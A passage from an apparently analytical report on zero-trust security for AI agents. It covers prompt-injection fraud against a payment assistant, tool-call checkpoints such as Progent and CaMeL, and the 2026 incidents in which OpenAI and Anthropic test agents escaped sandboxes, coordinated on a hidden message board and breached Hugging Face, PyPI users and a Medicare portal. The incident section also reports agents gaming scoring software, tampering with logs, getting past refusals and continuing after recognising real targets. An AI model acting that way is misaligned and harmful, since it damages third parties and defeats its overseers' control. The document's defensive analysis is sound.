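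Several of these critics sell alternatives, and none of their comments includes evidence that an alternative works better. Still, the fraud against the clerk shows that their main point is right. The example token names the right user and agent, has the right audience and scope, and is still valid when the assistant changes the account number. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes validating an agent's identity, code and model at every critical operation, but the clerk's assistant would pass each time.

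The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials to get more access. Biometric Update reports that, under the later tenets, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. So identity standards are necessary, and a company can use them to enforce part of the user's purpose if someone states that part precisely beforehand.

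The opinion piece on verified users describes its author's test of a company assistant that files access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

The proposed solution is a record that names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request to view the dashboard. The user confirms these details, and the request system accepts the record once. If the agent tried to grant access directly, it would fail, whatever its reason for trying. This suits a form with a few known fields, but it is much harder for a task like "go through the supplier mail and pay whatever is due", because the user doesn't know in advance what she is authorizing.

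### Asking the user every time

An assistant that asks the clerk for approval whenever it needs to do something new may ask so often that she stops reading the requests. If she has 60 invoices and each one takes four tool calls, she would have to give 240 approvals, which would take 40 minutes at ten seconds each. The fraudster's change would be one of those 240, and she might not notice it.

This is *consent fatigue*. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it with an attack on second authentication factors, in which a criminal who has someone's password sends them repeated login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can train its user to do the same, even if no attacker is sending the prompts. The log will then record the clerk's approval of the fraudulent change, making her look more responsible than she was.

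US officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said at a conference in October 2026 that a human always has to be in the loop, as reported in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies have the staff to keep someone involved at every step. He would rather restrict agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back. He said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

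Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans", sets of actions that the user approves before the agent starts. The clerk might approve a plan to read the supplier mail and pay invoices up to $10,000 to accounts already on file. The change of account would fall outside the plan and produce a prompt. It would perhaps be the only one that morning, so she would be more likely to read it. But the plan has to separate routine actions from risky ones correctly. If it also let the assistant update supplier records, the clerk would see no prompt.

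The clerk also has to give the approval herself. If the assistant operates her screen and can press the "approve" button, a click doesn't show that she consented. For risky requests, the opinion piece recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey device. SpruceID would also let another agent approve requests if a human had authorized it. That would save the clerk time, but the second agent could fall for the same fake email if it reads the same mailbox.

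Prompts to the user can create another risk. MCP has a feature called *elicitation*, which sends the user a request for more information during a task. Such a request can prevent mistakes, for instance by checking which of two invoices the clerk meant. But somebody could use one to ask for her password, which would make impersonation possible again. Fisher and Galluzzo note MCP's warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

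### Agents that customers bring

A company can decide which agents its employees use, but a ticket shop can't control which agents its customers use. Suppose a man gives his personal agent his password and asks it to buy two concert tickets. The shop sees a valid login from a regular customer. If the agent buys 20 tickets by mistake, the shop can't tell whether the man, his agent or a thief placed the order. To cut off the agent's access to the shop, he has to change his own password.

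NIST SP 800-207 and the concept paper mostly left out this case, but the October tenets cover consumers, and NIST plans a consumer demonstration.

Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkeys, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as in its early phases. With such a credential, the shop could limit the agent to two tickets, and the customer could revoke its access without changing his password.

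Fisher and Galluzzo report broad agreement that people will use a secure way to authorize an agent only if it is also easy, because sharing a password takes a few seconds and works on nearly every website. A shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself gives its customers another reason to use agents that log in as them.

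## Checking each action an agent takes, 2025 to 2026

A token can show that the assistant is acting for the clerk, but not whether she wants the printing firm's account number changed. Several research groups have therefore built software that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks calls that don't fit the task. Some of these systems stop nearly every attack in a standard benchmark, though they can also block legitimate work.

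### A checkpoint outside the model

An agent's model only writes requests for tool calls, and ordinary software carries them out. The new systems put a policy enforcement point (PEP) between the model and that software. The PEP passes a request to the tool only if a policy decision point (PDP) approves it. Both run outside the model, so a planted instruction may change what the model requests without changing the rules applied to it.

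Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that tool calls are a natural place to check an agent's actions. An agent affects the outside world only through these calls. Each call also has a name and separate arguments, such as an amount and an account number, whereas the model's reasoning is free text.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design from the company SuperAgentX AI, describes each request by its principal (the paper's term for the subject), action, resource and context. For the payment to the printing firm, the subject is the assistant acting for the clerk, the action is scheduling a payment, and the resource is the company's bank account. The context might include the time, the task and the assistant's earlier calls. To catch the fraud, the PDP must also check the arguments, especially the account number.

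Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, can run as a proxy between an existing agent product and its tools. Tools built into the product bypass the proxy, so a developer has to add the check to the agent's own code to protect them.

### Three rules for the clerk's assistant

Suppose the company writes this policy:

1. The assistant may read the clerk's mail, supplier records and purchase orders.
2. It may schedule a payment of up to $10,000 to the account on file for a supplier.
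3. It may send email if the clerk is the only recipient.

The PDP refuses everything else. The clerk asks the assistant to pay whatever is due, and the model falls for the fraudster's email about new bank details:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the morning's mail | Allowed by rule 1 |
| Look up the printing firm | Allowed by rule 1 |
| Replace the firm's account number | Refused, because no rule allows it |
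| Pay $8,200 to the fraudster's account | Refused, because the account is not on file |
| Pay $8,200 to the account on file | Allowed by rule 2 |
| Email the clerk a list of payments | Allowed by rule 3 |

Rule 2 works only if the PDP itself looks up the account number in the supplier records. If the PDP relied on the assistant to report the number on file, the fraudster's email could influence that report too.

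The policy also has a gap. If a dishonest supplier already on file planted an instruction to pay it $9,900 that nobody owed, rule 2 would allow the payment. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, showed a similar gap in tests. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, it reduced the measured attack success rate from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. But planted instructions still diverted payments to known payees, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks.

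Strict rules also block some genuine payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models and 20 combinations of task and attack. When there was no attack, the gateway's list of allowed payees reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate payment to a new payee. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. But the models did request seven tool calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them. A company might accept some lost work for that protection, but 20 combinations are too few to show how much the gateway provides.

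As models become more resistant to attacks, ordinary tests show less about how well the checkpoint works. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. This simulates a model that an attacker fully controls, so the result depends only on the checkpoint.

### Progent and permissions that change

Progent's rules resemble the clerk's policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. The software applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it tells the agent why it blocked a call so the agent can try something else. The software makes these decisions without using a language model.

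A language model writes the rules for each task, based on the user's request and the available tools. It can also propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent mail and posting the summary on Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission. Both requests for permission come from email text, but only the one based on Alice's list is legitimate.

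Progent doesn't try to work out which email to believe. It checks whether a change would give the agent any new permission. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically replaces P with a new policy P′ only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A new policy takes effect without approval if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares the two policies. Any other change needs approval from a person or an automatic rule, depending on what the company chooses. An attacker who deceives the model that writes the rules therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval, but a careless user can still grant it.

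Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the rule writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They set Progent to approve every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the initial rules were never updated and zero when a person reviewed the rules, but the test with a reviewer assumed that person would never allow unrestricted payments. Only 6% of the proposed changes expanded permissions, so a user would see far fewer requests than if she had to approve every tool call.

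The benefit is smaller for models that already resist most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The supplier who asks for $9,900 would exploit the same limitation.

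### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tracks where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but not the mail, and writes the plan as a short program. The *quarantined* model reads the mail but has no tools, and can only return information such as a name or an amount. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

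For one invoice, the plan might look like this (simplified):

```python
mail = read_supplier_mail()
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier and amount", mail)
supplier = find_supplier(invoice.name)
pay(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

The fraudster's email can't add a step that changes the account number, because the privileged model finishes the plan before either model reads the email. But the email can still corrupt a value. If it gets the quarantined model to return $82,000 instead of $8,200, the program will try to pay $82,000.

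CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The clerk's company could require account numbers to come from its own records, but a rule for amounts is harder to write. One example rule in CaMeLoT forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This would block the clerk's company from paying any invoice, since the amount comes from a supplier's email. The company would need an exception, perhaps for amounts that match the purchase order.

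Much of CaMeL's protection comes from these policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies off and found that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. Two attacks in another category succeeded because the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a loop that could carry out whatever the file contained, which gave the attacker control of the plan. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

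*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted both Progent and CaMeL to run on the same AgentDojo tasks. Its report makes Progent look weaker than the developers' own test did:

| System and test | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, developers' test | 1.0% | About the same as without Progent | About the same or better |
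| Progent, adapted run | At least 3.2% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL, adapted run | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw, its own test | Below Progent's | 60.8% | 56.6% |

In tests with GPT-4o reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as the same model without a defense.

Sources disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, which doesn't fit a completion rate of about 30%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, may partly explain the difference. The privileged model must be given the format of a tool's output in advance, but AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. CaMeL's developers added it for their tests,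 so a rerun without it would understate CaMeL's performance. The two unfavorable results come from papers that promote other systems, but both found a large loss in task performance, so companies should probably expect some loss.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, a system that uses similar labels. It assigns them as tools read data, one for whether the data is trustworthy and another for who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that a policy based on such labels can also consider the labels on the context in which the model chose a call. If an outside email enters that context, every later call may become suspect, including harmless ones. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping outside text away from the planning model. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), researchers still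 need more efficient ways to track data and sound rules for when to relax a label.

Some attacks remain even when the tracking works. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems left nearly the same few cases unsolved, including payments based on instructions in a document. If the clerk asks her assistant to pay what an invoice says, the assistant has to follow the invoice to do the task. The labels can show that the amount came from a supplier, but not whether the company owes it.

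### When every step is allowed

Suppose a payroll agent may read the salary file and send email. A PDP that judges each request separately will allow both, even if the email contains everybody's salary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a related point about sandboxes, which confine a program to certain resources. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message.

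A PDP that remembers earlier requests can enforce more rules than one that judges each request alone. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged on its own and any violation occurs at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can repair it.

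In symbols, let σ be a run, σ[1..i] its first i steps, and G the set of acceptable histories. A monitor of this kind can enforce only rules of the form

σ is acceptable if and only if σ[1..i] ∈ G for every i.

Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. The payroll agent illustrates the difference:

| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? |
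|---|---|
| The agent sends no email after reading the salary file | Yes. The monitor remembers that the agent read the file and blocks the next email |
| The agent eventually closes every support ticket it opens | No. However long a ticket has been open, the agent might still close it |
| The agent's emails reveal nothing about salaries | No. This depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different |

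The last rule concerns *information flow*. Suppose the agent emails an outsider that a meeting is at three o'clock if the director earns more than $200,000, and at four o'clock if she earns less. The email doesn't include her salary, and a monitor that checks only this run can't detect whether the time depends on it. Detecting that would require comparing the run with another in which her salary was different.

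A company can instead prevent the leak with a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside email after the agent reads the salary file, but this also blocks harmless emails about parking. Labels like CaMeL's are more precise because they can allow an email that contains no salary data. If the labels track only copied data, however, they miss the meeting trick. Extending them to every decision based on salary data would catch it, but would also lead to many harmless messages being blocked.

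The ticket rule is easier to approximate. If the company gives the agent 24 hours to close a ticket, a monitor can detect when the deadline has passed, but it can't make the agent close the ticket.

Software can check more if it has the plan before the agent starts. CaMeLoT translates the program that CaMeL's privileged model writes into a map of all the paths the program could take. A *model checker* then searches the map for paths that break rules about the order and completion of steps. It can verify that every path closes the ticket, or that an agent in a security team gets approval before it disconnects a computer. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path, and the privileged model can revise the plan before any tool runs.

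This doesn't contradict Schneider's result, because CaMeLoT examines many possible runs in advance instead of monitoring one. The map is an approximation that allows loops to run any number of times, so the checker may reject a safe plan. The method also requires a complete plan at the start, which many agents don't have.

### Carrying warnings along a chain

A PDP's memory helps only if it covers every agent involved in the task. If one agent reads the salary file and passes the contents to another agent that sends the email, two separate PDPs may each receive a request that looks harmless on its own.

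Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose sharing security information along the whole chain. They distinguish the authority that an agent received, D, from the authority it may use at time t, E(t), and require that

E(t) ⊆ D.

The agent may lose permissions during the task but never gain any beyond the original grant. Suppose the chain runs from the clerk's assistant to an invoice checker and then a document reader, and another program reports that the reader has opened a scanned invoice containing a planted instruction. The PDP could then refuse the assistant's payment for that invoice, even though all three agents still have valid tokens, while work on other invoices continues. A warning that the assistant is compromised can likewise restrict what the checker and reader may do. If required security information is missing or out of date, the PDP refuses the request.

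Khan and Syed's paper proposes a model with worked examples and leaves experimental evaluation to future work. The model acts on reports of compromise but does not detect compromise itself. If nobody notices the instruction in the invoice, all three agents keep their permissions. An organization would also have to trust warnings from agents it doesn't run, and a false warning could stop legitimate work.

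*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) ties permission to a single request. The request includes the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the context, the policy version, a time and a number used only once. The agent attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the receiver check that the request satisfies the policy without seeing private details. The clerk's assistant could prove to a bank that her payment limit covers $8,200 without revealing the limit.

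Such a proof would not work for a different payment, and the one-time number would prevent anyone from submitting the same payment twice. But if the account came from a fraudster's email and the policy allowed that account, the proof would still be valid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built only part of the design, without the link to the context. They also leave open how to ensure that the software carries out exactly the action it proved was allowed. Their work suggests that some of the cryptography is feasible, but they report no attack success rate to compare with Progent's or CaMeL's.

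### Limits for the task instead of habits

Zero trust systems often look for departures from a subject's normal behavior, such as the human resources employee suddenly opening more than 100 records. This works less well for an agent whose normal work changes with each request. The clerk's assistant may pay 60 invoices on Monday and read every supplier's record for an audit on Tuesday. A system that used Monday as its baseline would flag the audit but might miss one fraudulent payment among the 60.

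An alternative is to define what each task requires. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that sets which files, tools and network addresses it may use and how much data it may send. Software on each machine monitors the agent's requests to the operating system. If the agent breaks a limit, AEGIS can slow it down, withdraw its access to files, or stop it. AEGIS also checks whether one agent writes to a shared file that another then reads, which may be a sign that they are working together to remove data.

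AEGIS detected all four types of attack in the main test and raised no false alarms in the legitimate jobs. Li and colleagues call the limits "evasion-resistant" because disguising an action doesn't make it permitted. However, the limits alone detected only 75% of attacks in another experiment, and AEGIS needed a list of known attack patterns to detect the rest. An attacker can evidently do some damage within the limits. AEGIS also reports on behavior at intervals, one second in the main test, so it may not contain an attack until after the first harmful action. This makes it more useful against a slow theft of data than against a single large payment.

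### Who writes the rules

Someone still has to decide what a task requires. An administrator can write rules for supplier payments in advance, but not for every request an employee might make. AEGIS accepts handwritten limits and ready-made templates, and can also use a language model to derive limits from the task description. Progent combines fixed company rules with rules that a model writes for the task.

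Judging by Progent's results, models write rules fairly well, but they lack some of the knowledge people have. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues could reduce the failure rate to zero by writing the rules themselves, because they knew which tools to trust.

Turning a written policy into exact checks can also introduce mistakes. In the NOMOS tests, an attacker's calendar event got through because the check was less strict than the policy's wording. In another case, the agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid. A more accurate translation would fix the calendar problem, but the email case requires someone to consider whether the policy itself is right.

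A vague request such as "pay whatever is due" is hard for both people and models to write rules for, because much of the information they need is in mail the assistant has not read yet.

Governments have begun to publish guidance for companies that adopt agents. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). NIST has also proposed *control overlays*, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as complete sets of security controls adapted from NIST's general baselines. The proposed uses include single agents and systems of several agents. An overlay can give a company a common starting point, but the company must still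 decide which payments the clerk's assistant may make.

### A language model as the decision point

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, have language models judge the access requests themselves. Three "core" agents check identity, certificates and known threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, supporting agents examine matters such as the condition of the device. Each agent i gives a trust score sᵢ and its confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then calculates a weighted average,

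T = Σcᵢsᵢ / Σcᵢ,

and allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network.

A weakness of this formula is that a warning given with low confidence can have almost no effect. In a hypothetical example, three agents each give a score of 1.0 with confidence 0.9, while a supporting agent suspects an attack and gives 0.2 with confidence 0.3. The result is T = 2.76 / 3.0 = 0.92, which passes the threshold of 0.85 that Roy and colleagues use for a classified network.

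The system was tested on 160 invented requests in a simulated military network, with Llama 3.1 used for every agent. It made the right decision in 95% of cases, allowing three requests it should have refused and refusing five it should have allowed. The exact error rates are uncertain because the results table contains 78 requests to refuse and 82 to allow, although the dataset had 80 of each.

Ordinary if-then rules for the same policies got all 160 requests right. In a comparison on one request, the rules took less than a millisecond, while the language models took about 46 seconds with only the core agents. A request that also needed the supporting agents took 134 seconds. If the clerk's assistant made 240 tool calls one after another, the language models would take between three and nine hours to check them.

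The dataset favored simple rules because the bad requests had clear faults, such as a failed second authentication factor or missing updates. Roy and colleagues argue that language models can respond to new threats, explain their decisions and adapt to new policies without an administrator rewriting the rules. These abilities would be useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the models handle new threats better than rules do. The models may also make different decisions on the same request, which makes it harder for an auditor to check a decision.

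A language model in the PDP also gives attackers another model to deceive. Someone could write "already approved by the security team" in a payment's reference field, and the model might treat this as true. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 about attackers who trick automated security software, and their warning applies directly here.

Roy and colleagues are too optimistic in claiming that a compromised agent could at worst block legitimate access because it can't grant access alone. In one of their examples, a drone uses a copied certificate. The certificate agent allows its request, and only the identity agent refuses. An attacker who deceived the identity agent would remove the only refusal, and the supporting agents might then let the drone in. All the agents also use the same language model, so a text that deceives one may deceive several.

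Progent also uses a language model, but only to write and update rules. Ordinary code checks each tool call against those rules, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get the PDP to allow a call that breaks them.

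## Agents that entered other organizations' systems in 2026

Researchers mostly tested these checks in simulated offices, against attackers who planted instructions for an agent to find. Between April and July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organizations' real systems without any attacker tricking them. The agents were working on tasks their developers had set, and they lacked the safeguards of the public versions.

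### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can find and exploit security flaws. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, agents work in sandboxes that should have no connection to the internet or to OpenAI's other systems. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service, Artifactory, that fetched packages. OpenAI explains in an August 2026 technical report that the agents got out of their sandboxes through this service.

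The trouble began in May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until they had a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't have to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were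 back on the internet by the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might have material that would help with their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' access tokens on the public internet and used them along with flaws in the platform's software. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the production programs that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a key to the company's VPN and used it to connect an outside machine, which gave them a route to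 internal source code.

Some of Hugging Face's least-privilege limits worked. One agent got the temporary credentials of a production machine and could read information about that machine, but the system denied its requests for broader lists and stored secrets. Other agents obtained secrets by other routes.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure led to a separate investigation, which turned up stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. On July 20, the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same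 incident.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at the company. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they also counted more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

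The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days on getting the scoring software to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. The two accounts could describe different agents, but a company that expected agents only to search for answers might guard the answer files and leave the scoring software exposed.

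The agents seem to have looked for other routes mainly when they were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### Anthropic's tests and three organizations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model got into a real organization's systems. Three organizations were affected. In each run, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

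In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognized at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.

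Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

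In the last case, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and ended the attack.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is partly fair, since the models had false information about where they were. But Opus 4.7 kept going after recognizing that a system was real, and Anthropic itself writes that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behavior. The companies whose systems were entered couldn't tell that a model was treating the intrusion as an exercise. They had to rely on their own checks, which the models got past with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

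The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine in Australia. It had been given internet access for this work, so it could reach outside systems without a sandbox failure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

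Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent broke into the portal early on June 19 and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had not needed an account or password, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

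The portal refused the agent at first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The refusal was the right access decision, but a flaw in an old system let the agent get around it.

Information Age reports that OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until September 10, when it wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's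 systems failed to detect the break-in and that Albanese said investigators would look into why.

There may have been another break-in, at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described contacts with three other Australian sites, including the bureau, as "entirely normal". But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the state's premier said an agent had got into a research database there, and that OpenAI told a parliamentary committee in October that it had notified the state of improper access. Either Marles's assessment was too optimistic or these were separate events.

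| Case | What people relied on | Access decision in the agent's way | Whose system | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's sandbox | Yes, but agents had other people's valid tokens and exploited flaws | Hugging Face, and accounts at other services | Hugging Face, within five days |
| Company with the same name | A test environment without internet | Weak | A real company | Anthropic, in July |
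| Malicious package | A test environment without internet | Little, since PyPI lets the public open accounts and publish | A security company, and others that ran the package | PyPI removed it after an hour, and Anthropic found the cause in July |
| Scan of 9,000 targets | A test environment without internet | Weak | Another company | Anthropic, in July |
| Medicare portal | The portal's own refusal | Yes, but a flaw let the agent around it | Services Australia | OpenAI, almost eight weeks later |

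### What zero trust would have changed

Three things went wrong in these cases, sometimes together: an environment meant to be isolated was not, a resource's own checks were weak, or an agent used valid access for something outside its task.

Zero trust is most useful against weak checks at the resource. A company that authenticates every caller and gives each account only the access it needs doesn't leave an application open to whoever finds it. But the affected organization has to set up these controls itself, because nothing OpenAI or Anthropic installs in its own network can replace them. Zero trust also fits the Medicare portal less neatly, because the portal served outside researchers and the tenets in NIST's guide don't cover anonymous public use. Services Australia could still have put the non-public files behind a separate checkpoint, so that a flaw in the public part wouldn't expose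 them.

Both developers relied on a perimeter to keep the agents in, and both perimeters failed. Under zero trust, a developer would assume that any agent inside may misbehave, give each its own credential and check every outgoing request. In Anthropic's case, a gateway that refused all outside addresses would probably have been enough, because the models left by an open path. OpenAI already had something like a gateway in Artifactory, which stood between the agents and the public internet, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in it. Because an enforcement point is also software, agents that are good at finding software flaws can look for them there.

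The agents used valid access for actions outside their task. Prompt injection exploits the same gap, though here nobody planted an instruction. The agents were allowed to use Artifactory, so their notes to each other passed the same checks as any other use. Separate credentials would have shown which agent wrote each note. To prevent the notes, OpenAI would have needed a rule about the action itself, such as allowing agents to download packages but not write anything. Similarly, Mythos 5 registered its PyPI account rather than stealing one, and PyPI had no way to tell that the package was part of an exercise.

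The stolen Hugging Face tokens are an intermediate case because they were valid but belonged to other people. If they had been tied to a private key, as in DPoP, an agent that found only the tokens could not have used them.

In most of the cases, the agent went outside its task after it met an obstacle, such as an unsolvable exercise, a target it couldn't reach or a refusal. Companies can design access checks knowing that most employees who see "access denied" will ask a colleague or give up. An agent trained to be persistent may instead treat the refusal as part of the problem to solve. Stricter checks produce more refusals, so they may also produce more attempts to get around the checks, though nobody seems to have measured this.

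### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and is rebuilding the rest on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. This assumption is close to NIST's starting point for zero trust. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. The company no longer wants its security to depend on a single sandbox or supporting service.

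OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the alert on June 27 also worked, and staff let the run continue, so a new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

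In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report the New South Wales case within 48 hours, according to Infobae. OpenAI had taken four weeks to report the Medicare break-in after recording it.

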